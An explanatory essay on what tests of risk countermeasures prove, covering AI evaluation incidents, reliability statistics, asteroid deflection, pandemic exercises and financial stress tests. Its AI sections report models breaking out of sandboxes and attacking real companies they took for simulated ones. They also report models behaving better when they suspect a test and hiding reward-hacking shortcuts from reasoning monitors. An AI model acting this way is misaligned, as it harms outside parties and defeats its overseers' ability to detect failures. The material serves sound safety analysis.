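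A model's own caution should have been a second safeguard, since a careful model would stop on finding that its target was real. But the testers had wrongly told the models that there was no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat real companies as part of the game. The same mistake removed the barrier and weakened the caution meant to back it up, much as the timekeeping module did in the imaginary grid. Mythos 5's reasoning could also have disabled a third safeguard. When Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed this case because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

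All three causes of failure appear in Anthropic's account, though the evidence for them is uneven. Part of the failure came from things Anthropic had not listed. It had never tested a model on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that a large security effort begun in April also passed over tests run by outside companies. The clinic made the same kind of omission when it left other health services off its diagram.

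Misjudgement is the best documented of the three. Anthropic had described milder forms of both the biased reasoning and the recklessness in earlier reports on its models, but the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. It had also relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

There is less evidence of a known danger that nobody acted on. Anthropic's automated checks had flagged some training exercises in which a model could earn rewards by cheating, and human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the warnings. Anthropic suspects that such exercises contributed to the models' behaviour but could not identify a single root cause. Nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that anyone had noticed the open connection and left it unfixed, as NASA's managers did with the joint.

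The mistake came to light because another company had disclosed its own. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had noticed nothing. Google also heard from Irregular in late July. It judged that its cases did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and confirmed them only in September. If OpenAI had made the same choice about Hugging Face, Irregular's connection might well have stayed open longer.

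Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to watch each run as it happens. It also wants limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may turn out to be false. An engineer could have checked in a few minutes whether a test machine could reach the internet, whereas predicting how Mythos 5 would reason about a partly real exercise would have taken unusual foresight.

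## Trials of technical countermeasures: what a passed test proves

Most countermeasures work in some situations and fail in others, and each trial covers only one situation. How much a clean record proves depends on how many trials there were and how well they represent real use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a backup controller has taken over correctly in all *n* of its trials. If it really fails at a rate *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the highest failure rate that would still produce the record 5% of the time:

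(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To support a rate of one in a million, they need about three million such trials. By the same calculation, Raju would need 4.2 million reactor-years without a core melt to confirm Areva's estimate of one in 1.4 million reactor-years.

A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. Strictly, the count of trials starts again after a repair, because the repaired system is a different system.

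Raju starts by assuming that every failure rate is equally likely. On that assumption, a system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of running for another year without failing.

Some safety-critical systems must meet far stricter requirements than this. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that requirements for less than one failure in a billion hours led them to study the problem. Confirming that rate would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A manufacturer running 1,000 copies side by side would still need 340 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in their original paper that requirements for the most critical software often approach or exceed what engineers can achieve, and even more often what they can demonstrate. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the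 reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Redundancy does not remove the need for so many trials, because redundant versions can share failures. If three teams each write a version of the controller, and each version passes 3,000 trials, each has a failure rate below about one in 1,000. If the versions failed independently, multiplying the three rates would give a joint failure rate below about one in a billion. But if 5% of failures are shared, as in the imaginary grid, all three fail together about once in 20,000 demands. To show directly that joint failures are as rare as one in a billion,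 the teams would again need three billion trials.

*Design for Validation* therefore recommends designing systems whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities nobody can measure accurately. It also quotes an official of the British authority that certified the Airbus A320, who admitted that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

### Adding evidence of other kinds

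Besides running trials, engineers can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. They can build in a margin, for example by designing a bridge to carry several times the heaviest expected load. They can also analyse the design for shared weaknesses, as with the timekeeping module.

Such evidence can greatly strengthen a modest number of trials. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that their proof is sound, and the controller cannot fail if it is. They have also run 3,000 clean trials, so even if the proof is flawed the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. The combined risk is then roughly

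0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

It would take 300,000 trials to support the same figure by trials alone. The 99% is a judgement, like the chance of error in the formula of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg. The proof and the trials can also share a mistake. The requirements for the Mars Polar Lander's software left out the false touchdown signal, so neither a proof that the software met those requirements nor trials based on them would have covered it.

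This reply is weaker for current AI models because, as Touzet and colleagues point out, developers cannot prove that the models will meet a safety requirement. A margin is also hard to define without a measure of load. Developers can prove things about the permissions and barriers around a model, but they depend heavily on tests for the model's own behavior.

### One spacecraft and one asteroid

Governments can seldom test a countermeasure against a societal-scale risk at full size, but asteroid defence is an exception. On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART (Double Asteroid Redirection Test) into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither threatened the Earth. Before the test, NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds in the time Dimorphos took to complete an orbit. The impact shortened that time, originally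 11 hours and 55 minutes, by 33 minutes. This was much more than predicted, according to the European Space Agency report *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026).

As a statistic, one success is worth almost nothing, because a method that fails 95% of the time still succeeds once in 20 attempts. DART was far more informative than that because physics connects this impact to others. The change in the asteroid's speed is

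Δv = β × *m* × *v* ÷ *M*

where *m* and *v* are the spacecraft's mass and its speed relative to the asteroid, and *M* is the asteroid's mass. The factor β allows for debris. Rock that flies backwards from the crater pushes the asteroid forwards, much as exhaust pushes a rocket. With no debris β would be 1, so engineers could count on a minimum push before they had tested anything, provided the asteroid stayed in one piece. As Greenwood reports in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission*, NASA found that the debris had increased the effect.

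The value of β may be quite different on another asteroid, because it depends on what the asteroid is made of and how firmly it holds together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous asteroid needs a push of 2 millimetres per second and the spacecraft alone would supply 0.8. The mission succeeds if β is 3, which makes the push 2.4, but fails if β is 2, which makes it 1.6. Size matters even more. An asteroid twice as wide as Dimorphos and equally dense has eight times the mass, so the same impact would change its speed by an eighth as much.

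ESA sent a probe, Hera, to find out what the impact had done. It has arrived, and ESA published its first images of Dimorphos in November 2026. The side that DART struck is now a flattened crater as wide as the asteroid. Dimorphos is tumbling, and hundreds of boulders a few metres across are orbiting the pair. Astronomers using telescopes on Earth had measured the new orbit but had not established what had happened to the asteroid. If the impact threw out the boulders, anyone planning a real deflection would also have to work out where such debris would go. Hera is due to move closer in December and to release two small satellites in January 2027 to study the asteroid's interior and the material around it.

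DART also demonstrated a smaller push than most real emergencies would need. It changed Dimorphos's speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second. As a rough guide, an asteroid that gets a push along its orbit around the Sun drifts by three times Δv multiplied by the time available. Ten years of warning would give

3 × 0.0027 × 315,000,000 ≈ 2,600,000 metres

or 2,600 kilometres, which is less than half the Earth's radius. To deflect an asteroid of this size that was heading for the middle of the Earth, planners would need a heavier spacecraft, several impacts or more warning. The trial could not show whether astronomers would find the asteroid in time, or whether governments would agree to launch.

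### When a trial counts

The rule of three works only if the trials are a fair sample of what will happen in use. This requires three conditions:

- the test resembles real use;
- the system does not behave differently because it is in a test;
- if the system fails, somebody sees it.

DART easily met the last two conditions, because Dimorphos would have responded to the impact the same way whether or not it was a test, and telescopes would have seen a failure. The remaining doubts are all about whether other asteroids resemble Dimorphos.

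Running more trials does not make up for trials that differ from real use. If the tests leave out a kind of situation that makes up 2% of real use, and the system always fails in it, the system will fail 2% of the time even after passing a million trials. High voltage was this kind of situation for load shedding on the Iberian grid.

Some good tests deliberately differ from ordinary use. A tester who wants to find failures can choose the hardest cases and doesn't need a representative sample. But the test's failure rate can then be a misleading estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because hard cases may make it too high and omitted cases may make it too low.

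A machine does not need intelligence to violate the second condition. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. An AI model can do something similar without anyone programming it to.

### Fewer escapes and more suspicion

In one of its safety tests, Anthropic puts a model in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a computer environment meant to be sealed off, and records whether the model uses files or credentials from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives these results:

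| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This looks like a large improvement on Mythos 5, the model involved in the worst of Anthropic's incidents earlier in the year. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

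A simple calculation shows how much suspicion would be needed to explain the whole improvement. Suppose Mythos 5.2 is as prone to leave the sandbox as Mythos 5 was, but holds back in a share *t* of those cases because it suspects a test. Then

(1 − *t*) × 39% = 3.1%, so *t* ≈ 0.92

Suspicion would have to hold the model back in about 92% of the cases. The nearest published figure is much lower. cheema reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic examined the model's internal states during a different set of tests, and a judge scored whether awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. It had in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. If suspicion had prevented every escape in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, the escape rate in the rest would be about 5.4%, still far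 below 39%.

Much of the improvement is therefore probably real, but the evidence is thin because nobody has published the share for the sandbox test itself. Suspicion could also make behavior worse, as in the earlier incidents, because a model that thinks nothing is real may take more risks. cheema complains that Anthropic's published results for Mythos 5.2 show little or nothing about whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

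Researchers can measure how a model's beliefs about a task affect its behavior by running the task twice and changing only what the model has reason to believe about it. *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability causally affect whether it games a task. A developer could use the same approach to estimate how much a test result depends on the model's suspicion that it is being tested, but only if the model believes the altered cues.

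Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden aims that affect their behaviour everywhere. It gives four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, these models' own training, and tests of the models themselves. This strategy has the same weakness as adding a proof to a set of trials, because one problem can undermine several kinds of evidence. If models recognise tests, that could undermine both the current results and the experience with earlier models. The report lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than Anthropic believes.

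The incidents had already reduced Anthropic's confidence. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

The third condition, that somebody sees the failures, is especially hard to meet when a countermeasure also affects the evidence. AI models in training sometimes take shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or monitoring software can often spot a shortcut there. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning in one training run.

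Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions track the real number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A team that counted suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement even though the total number of shortcuts rose.

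FMEA has a column for this. With illustrative ratings, the row for shortcuts might change as follows:

| | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 5 | 6 | 3 | 90 |
| After it, judging by the words in the reasoning | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 |
| After it, judging by the solutions | 5 | 6 | 5 | 150 |

The penalty made the failure harder to detect and did not reduce its occurrence. A team that re-rated only occurrence, using the reasoning as evidence, would have recorded a success. The RPN has faults, but its separate detection rating at least prompts the team to ask whether it can still see the failure.

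Google had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the process that applied the penalty. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused them to fall in the other one. Both conclusions come from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to larger runs. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

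Developers can lose this evidence in other ways too. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with openly available models and a different penalty, which keeps a model's output close to what it was before training. The model still learned to take shortcuts, but its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be better than all current models at controlling what its written reasoning shows. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for that ability did not exist yet.

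Testers can adjust the rule of three for missed failures and for a model's recognition of tests if they know how common each is. Suppose a model recognises half of the trials as tests and behaves well in them as a result, and monitors catch only half of the failures in the rest. The trials then reveal a quarter of the failures they should, so 300 clean trials count as 75, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 4%. Four times as many clean trials would bring the limit back to 1%. But if the model recognises every test, or the monitors catch nothing, no number of trials will help.

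### Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

Tests of AI models often have no threshold like NASA's 73 seconds, which left little to dispute afterwards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz 2026) discusses a set of biological tests in which Mythos 5.2 did moderately better than earlier models. Anthropic judged that the improvement did not put the model in a more dangerous category, and Mowshowitz asks what score would have. Without such a score, small increases could add up over successive releases, as under the hypothetical 10% rule. Mowshowitz agrees with this decision and thinks most such decisions turn out well, but doubts that the method would catch a model that did belong in the more dangerous category.

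## Drills and stress tests of institutions

Many countermeasures to societal-scale risks are organisations, such as health ministries, whose staff must share information, make decisions and move supplies under pressure. NASA could test asteroid deflection by crashing a spacecraft into a real asteroid, but a health ministry can't release a real virus to test its pandemic plan. Testing these organisations before a disaster therefore requires simulating one.

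### Types of exercise

| Type | What participants do | What it can reveal | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise, or tabletop | Talk through a scenario together | Two organisations that each expect the other to take charge | Steps that people describe but would not carry out |
| Command post exercise | Work at their usual desks and contact one another by phone and email | Slow decisions and messages that reach the wrong people | Missing staff and supplies further down |
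| Live drill | Carry out the task itself | Skipped steps and missing equipment | Shortages when every site needs help at once |
| Simulated shock, or stress test | Calculate what an invented shock would do to finances or stocks | Reserves that are too small | Anything the model leaves out |

Live drills provide the most direct evidence about what people do, especially when the drills are unannounced. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) describes such drills in New York City. People posing as patients went to emergency departments with symptoms and a travel history that suggested measles or MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease. According to *Mystery drills reveal ER care standard*, a summary of the study, staff masked and isolated the patient in 78% of 95 drills, and 39% of the 49 hospitals failed at least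 one.

It would be natural to conclude that 39% of the hospitals were bad at this and the rest were good. But the hospitals had almost two drills each. If all of them had the same 22% chance of failing any drill, the share that failed at least one of two would be

1 − 0.78² ≈ 0.39

This matches the result, assuming a failed drill means staff did not isolate the patient. The hospitals that passed both drills may just have been lucky.

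Surprise drills can also show which steps of a procedure people skip. CIDRAP's *Using fake avian flu patients, researchers show need for faster action* describes a set of drills in which staff checked the fake patients for symptoms in 93% of cases but asked about exposure in only 10%. In a discussion exercise, many of the same staff would probably have said they ask about both.

### Exercise Cygnus

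In October 2016 more than 950 people from British national and local government, the health service and six prisons spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020) describes this command post exercise, called Cygnus. The scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, when the government had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it. The virus would affect up to half the population and could cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Ministers and officials held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

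The evaluators judged the command structure sound but concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Nobody had an overview of all the plans, and the 2011 national strategy relied on some organisations that no longer existed. Some organisations had no written procedures and depended on staff who remembered the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

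The exercise also revealed a conflict between two parts of the response. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could look after them. Someone who analysed only the hospitals could have counted this plan as a strength.

Most of the local groups revised and rehearsed their plans in the months before the exercise, and some organisations wrote new ones. The bad result is more convincing because participants had plenty of notice, although some staff hadn't had time to train on the new plans.

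The exercise was so small that it probably also hid a weakness in local support. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that coordinate local public services in an emergency, took part. Public Health England's local managers could support all the participating forums in their area, but warned that they could not do this in a real pandemic. If every forum had needed the same help, demand would have been about five times as high.

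The most serious limitation was that the exercise started in the seventh week, when the virus was already everywhere, so participants could not practise stopping it. In an event tree, containment would already have failed. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2020) confirms that the exercise was not designed to consider other kinds of pandemic or ways to prevent widespread transmission.

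Exercise Alice, held eight months before Cygnus, simulated an outbreak of MERS with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts. Officials discussed containing it through quarantine, travel screening and using hotels to isolate people. COVID-19 called for measures like these on the scale of the pandemic simulated in Cygnus. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* of 2024, nobody at the health department or Public Health England considered the two exercises together and asked how to slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. Before 2020, no exercise in the UK had covered mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or lockdowns.

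Influenza was a defensible choice, since the government ranked it as the country's most severe civil emergency risk. But the last pandemic had also been influenza, and it was mild. The Inquiry concluded that this pandemic had given ministers and officials a false sense of security, so a mild real event can mislead people in the same way as an easy drill.

### What happened to the 22 lessons

The evaluators of Cygnus listed 22 detailed lessons. In June 2020, three months into Britain's first lockdown, eight had been fully addressed, six had been partly addressed and eight were still in progress, according to a government tally later published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). In November 2020, the Department of Health and Social Care stated that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and that "actions on all 22" had been taken forward. The two accounts are compatible, because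 work on a lesson can be taken forward without being finished.

Even the count of eight may be too high, because officials could mark a lesson as complete once they had written a document. They marked surge planning, which prepares hospitals and social care for a large influx of patients, as complete because the health service had produced two internal briefing papers, although it was still developing the guidance that hospital staff would follow. The Inquiry classed this work as incomplete.

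In February 2017 a cabinet subcommittee agreed that the government should consider encouraging people without essential jobs to stay at home, and should look at more radical ways to control transmission. The subcommittee set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to act on Cygnus, but the board's work plan two months later included neither idea.

The subcommittee never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Officials had moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union. That move doesn't explain the delay, because the Inquiry found that the board would have missed its 2018 deadline anyway. Some former ministers argued that the Yellowhammer planning helped, because it brought in about 15,000 extra staff and improved the government's knowledge of supply chains.

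Exercise Alice had even less effect. As with the shuttle's booster joint, people documented a danger but did not fix it. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing on how South Korea had handled MERS and a plan comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation. The department responsible for assigning the actions never did so, and officials completed neither the briefing nor the plan.

An exercise can make this worse by reassuring the people in charge. Matt Hancock, the health secretary from 2018, told the Inquiry that hearing about Cygnus and the board had reassured him because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". Yet an official had warned in 2017 that the programme lacked resources. Hancock had learned that a process existed, which was much less useful than knowing how many of the lessons were complete.

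Few outsiders could correct him, because few had seen the findings. The Local Government Association, which represents local councils, obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, through another organisation's legal action. It learned of Exercise Alice in 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning.

The Inquiry concluded that exercises and reports had become "an end in themselves", but it still called for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts challenging the planning of each exercise. It also recommended that governments publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise and a plan of action within six. Publication would let others notice if someone ignored a finding, though it would impose no penalty.

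### Exercise Pegasus

Britain ran its next big pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025, with thousands of participants from all four nations. The exercise simulated an outbreak of a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a ministerial statement republished on Parallel Parliament (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The three main days covered the emergence of the disease, its containment and the effort to limit its harm.

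This design corrected two of the main faults of Cygnus, because the virus was not influenza and participants had to respond from the start. It kept a third fault, since the government had confirmed the dates of all three days in advance, as an earlier statement on Parallel Parliament shows. The days were also three weeks apart, so they could reveal little about how well staff make decisions after months of work without a break.

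The findings so far are brief. The UK government (2026) reported in March that Pegasus had shown a need for clearer decision-making roles, frameworks and guidance, particularly for local services. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that 17 local resilience forums had already complained of inconsistent guidance and stretched resources in feedback after Solaris, a tabletop exercise held to prepare for Pegasus.

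Much of this repeats Cygnus, whose first recommendation was a single document setting out who does what in a pandemic. The Cabinet Office produced one for central government in 2025, nine years later. Pegasus covered different phases and a different disease, so the repeated finding doesn't prove that nothing had improved. To measure progress, the government would need to repeat part of an old exercise unchanged, alongside new scenarios that participants could not have prepared for.

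The Inquiry's standard would have required a report on the three main days by the end of January 2026. The government instead promised one for winter 2026, after a further phase on recovery planned for that summer, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament. It used early findings in its new pandemic strategy, but local services outside the government had to wait for the details, as they had after Cygnus.

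### Stress tests with a pass mark

Financial stress tests have a pass mark, which the pandemic exercises Cygnus and Pegasus did not. A regulator invents a recession, calculates how much a company would lose in it, and checks whether the company has enough capital (owners' money, which absorbs losses) to survive. A company that falls short must raise more, so the result has immediate consequences, unlike the findings of the pandemic exercises. But this also gives the company a reason to care more about passing than about being safe.

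Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guarantee a large share of American home loans, passed their regulator's stress tests for years before the US government had to take control of both in September 2008. Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, call the test "a spectacular failure" and find two main problems with how it treated ordinary 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. The regulator never updated the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, although the mortgage market was changing. The test also assumed too small a fall in house prices.

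An invented example shows how these errors combine. Suppose a company guarantees $1 trillion of mortgages. The regulator's model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default in the test recession and that each default will cost 25% of the loan:

0.02 × 0.25 × $1,000 billion = $5 billion

Lenders have since become less careful, so an updated model would predict that 4% default. The loss is then $10 billion. If house prices also fall further than the test assumes, 8% default and each default costs 40%, because the houses sell for less:

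0.08 × 0.40 × $1,000 billion = $32 billion

A company with $6 billion of capital passes the test but fails in the recession. If only the model were corrected, the estimated loss would still be less than a third of the real loss.

*Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013) describes the test as complex and fully disclosed. Disclosure meant that outsiders could in principle have found the faults. But a company that knows the model also knows which risks the model underestimates, and can take more of them without needing more capital. It may do this without meaning to cheat, because those loans look the most profitable. A regulator can publish the results and still change the scenario each year and refit the model to recent loans.

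American regulators used a stress test more successfully in 2009, during the financial crisis. They applied the same recession scenario to the 19 largest bank holding companies and published a result for each. Ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in total, and had six months to raise it. The Treasury promised to provide whatever private investors would not.

That promise made it easier to publish an honest result. A regulator that cannot rescue a failing bank may be tempted to choose a scenario that every bank can survive, since announcing a failure could start a panic. Confidence in the banks recovered after the results came out, and nearly all of the ten banks raised the money without the Treasury. The test probably contributed to the recovery, but the government was also lending to banks and guaranteeing their debts, so the test's separate effect is hard to measure.

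### Rehearsing an AI incident

Exercises on AI incidents are newer and have mostly been discussions. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held an exercise in which specialists from government and industry talked through a security incident involving an AI system. It held another that September, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about these incidents.

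A harder exercise could draw on the breaches of 2026. Google, for example, took more than a month to confirm publicly that Irregular's mistake had affected its models too. In a tabletop exercise, developers and regulators could work out who must warn whom, and how soon. To go further, an outside team could run a live drill. With the agreement of a developer's senior managers, it could plant convincing signs of a breach in the records of one test, without telling the staff who monitor that test. The team would then record how long the staff took to notice, whether they had the authority to stop other tests, and when they contacted the other companies that used the same supplier.

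Such a drill would test the people around the model, so it would not depend on whether the model can recognise a test. It would have to avoid real harm, such as a false public alarm, and the managers would need to stop it quickly if a real incident began. It would also reveal little about an AI system that deliberately hides the signs of a breach, because the outside team would plant signs it expects people to find.

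### Whether exercises improve the real response

Exercises use few resources compared with the disasters they simulate. Even if all 950 participants in Cygnus worked on it full time for three days, it took about 2,850 working days, or roughly 13 years of one person's work, plus the planning. The government learned from it, more than three years before COVID-19, that its plans were out of date, that social care might not cope and that nobody had an overview of who did what. Exercises had also repeatedly shown the importance of protective equipment. In 2020 the country as a whole did not run out, according to the health department's top official, but individual places had shortages.

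There is much less evidence that such findings lead to a better response. The clearest case from Cygnus is a law that officials drafted after the exercise to relax certain legal requirements during a pandemic. The draft became the initial basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. An exercise can therefore save time when officials follow up on it, though this case doesn't show how many lives or how much money the earlier draft saved.

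The UK Covid-19 Inquiry believes that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on the lessons of past exercises and had the system of exercises that the Inquiry recommends. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about what would have happened, not an observed result. The Inquiry also points to South Korea and Taiwan, which expanded testing quickly in 2020. Both had built up their systems after outbreaks of MERS or SARS, which are also caused by coronaviruses. They had learned from real epidemics, so their success is better evidence for acting on experience than for holding exercises. Britain had held many exercises since 2003, and the same problems with testing, tracing, isolation and hospital capacity kept coming up.

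Researchers could get stronger evidence from hospitals. A city could choose half of its emergency departments at random for regular surprise drills, require them to fix what went wrong, and compare how quickly the two halves isolated real measles patients over the next few years. New York ran 95 drills in about six months, so such a trial should be manageable. Nobody can do the same for national pandemic exercises, because there are few countries, pandemics are rare, and governments that take exercises seriously probably also spend more on hospitals and laboratories.

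## The case for precaution compared with failure analysis

In Exercise Cygnus, British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic, but the next pandemic was COVID-19. Supporters of the precautionary principle expect this kind of mistake, so they would restrict a dangerous technology without waiting for a full analysis. They disagree about how much the principle requires.

### Three versions of the principle

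The mildest well-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). When there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Principle 15 doesn't specify which measures to take, and a government can still reject a measure because it costs too much.

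A stronger version of the precautionary principle came from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network convened the meeting and published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants believed that decisions based on risk assessment had failed to protect people and the environment. Their version applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, even a minor or reversible one. It calls for precautionary measures even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. It also requires examining all the alternatives, including no action.

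Other writers limit the principle to catastrophes but make it stricter there. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) starts from a rule called *maximin*, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he would apply this rule only under four conditions:

- nobody has reliable knowledge of the probabilities;
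- the decision-makers care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could end in an unacceptable outcome;
- that outcome is realistic.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reserve the principle for risks of "ruin", meaning harm that could spread through a whole system and never be undone. They would forbid an activity that carries such a risk until scientists are nearly certain it is safe.

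### The argument from catastrophe

The catastrophe version rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. The technology could do irreversible harm to a whole society.
2. Nobody can trust an estimate of how likely this is.
3. People can bear to go without the technology's benefits.
4. Therefore society should restrict it until somebody shows that it is safe.

To support the first premise, Taleb and colleagues compare society to a gambler who can lose everything and never bet again. If each bet carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin after 10,000 bets is about 63%, and it approaches certainty as the number of bets grows. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

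The argument from repeated exposure assumes that the yearly risk stays the same. If the risk is one in 10,000 in the first year and halves every year after that, the total risk never exceeds two in 10,000, however long people use the technology. Repeated exposure is therefore a good reason to reject a technology if nobody is learning to control its danger, but a weaker one if the danger shrinks with experience.

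Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so that no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. But caution can carry a chance of ruin too. A world that gave up spaceflight to avoid some imagined disaster would also give up asteroid deflection. Both choices would then have infinite expected harm, and comparing them could not show which was better. Treating the harm as very large but finite avoids this problem.

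Taleb and colleagues' test for which technologies belong in this class is more useful. They ask whether the harm would stay local or spread. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would do limited damage and scientists have studied the risks extensively. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, because these can cross with wild plants and cannot then be recalled. An analyst can often answer this question without probabilities, just as an analyst of the imaginary grid could find the shared timekeeping module. Taleb and colleagues argue convincingly that a mistake with such a crop would be hard to reverse, but their argument that it could ruin a society is much less convincing, because a plant can spread without causing a disaster.

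The second premise has the most support from past analyses, such as the two very different official estimates for the Kansas laboratory, but it doesn't hold everywhere. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, would use cost-benefit analysis where people understand the outcomes and their probabilities well, and precaution where the evidence is poor but the danger is real.

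The third premise is weakest for technologies that people badly want. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution has almost no downside and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, nearly every decision rule recommends it. Real disputes are about precautions with serious downsides, including lost lives.

### Restriction has risks too

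In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) makes one main objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which is that they forbid every option, including doing nothing, when applied consistently. If a government must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, it must also avoid regulations that create such risks, and nearly all regulations do. A ban on nuclear power, for example, may lead a country to burn more coal. Longer testing protects patients from bad drugs but delays good ones.

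One of Sunstein's examples is a stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would have cost more than $200 million a year. It might have saved over 100 lives a year or as few as six. But spending also makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. By one estimate, every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, so the new limit could have caused about 29 deaths a year. Another estimate is $50 million per death, which gives four deaths a year. Sunstein endorses neither estimate and notes that researchers dispute the link between regulatory costs and deaths. He argues that anyone who must guard against the worst case has to count these deaths too.

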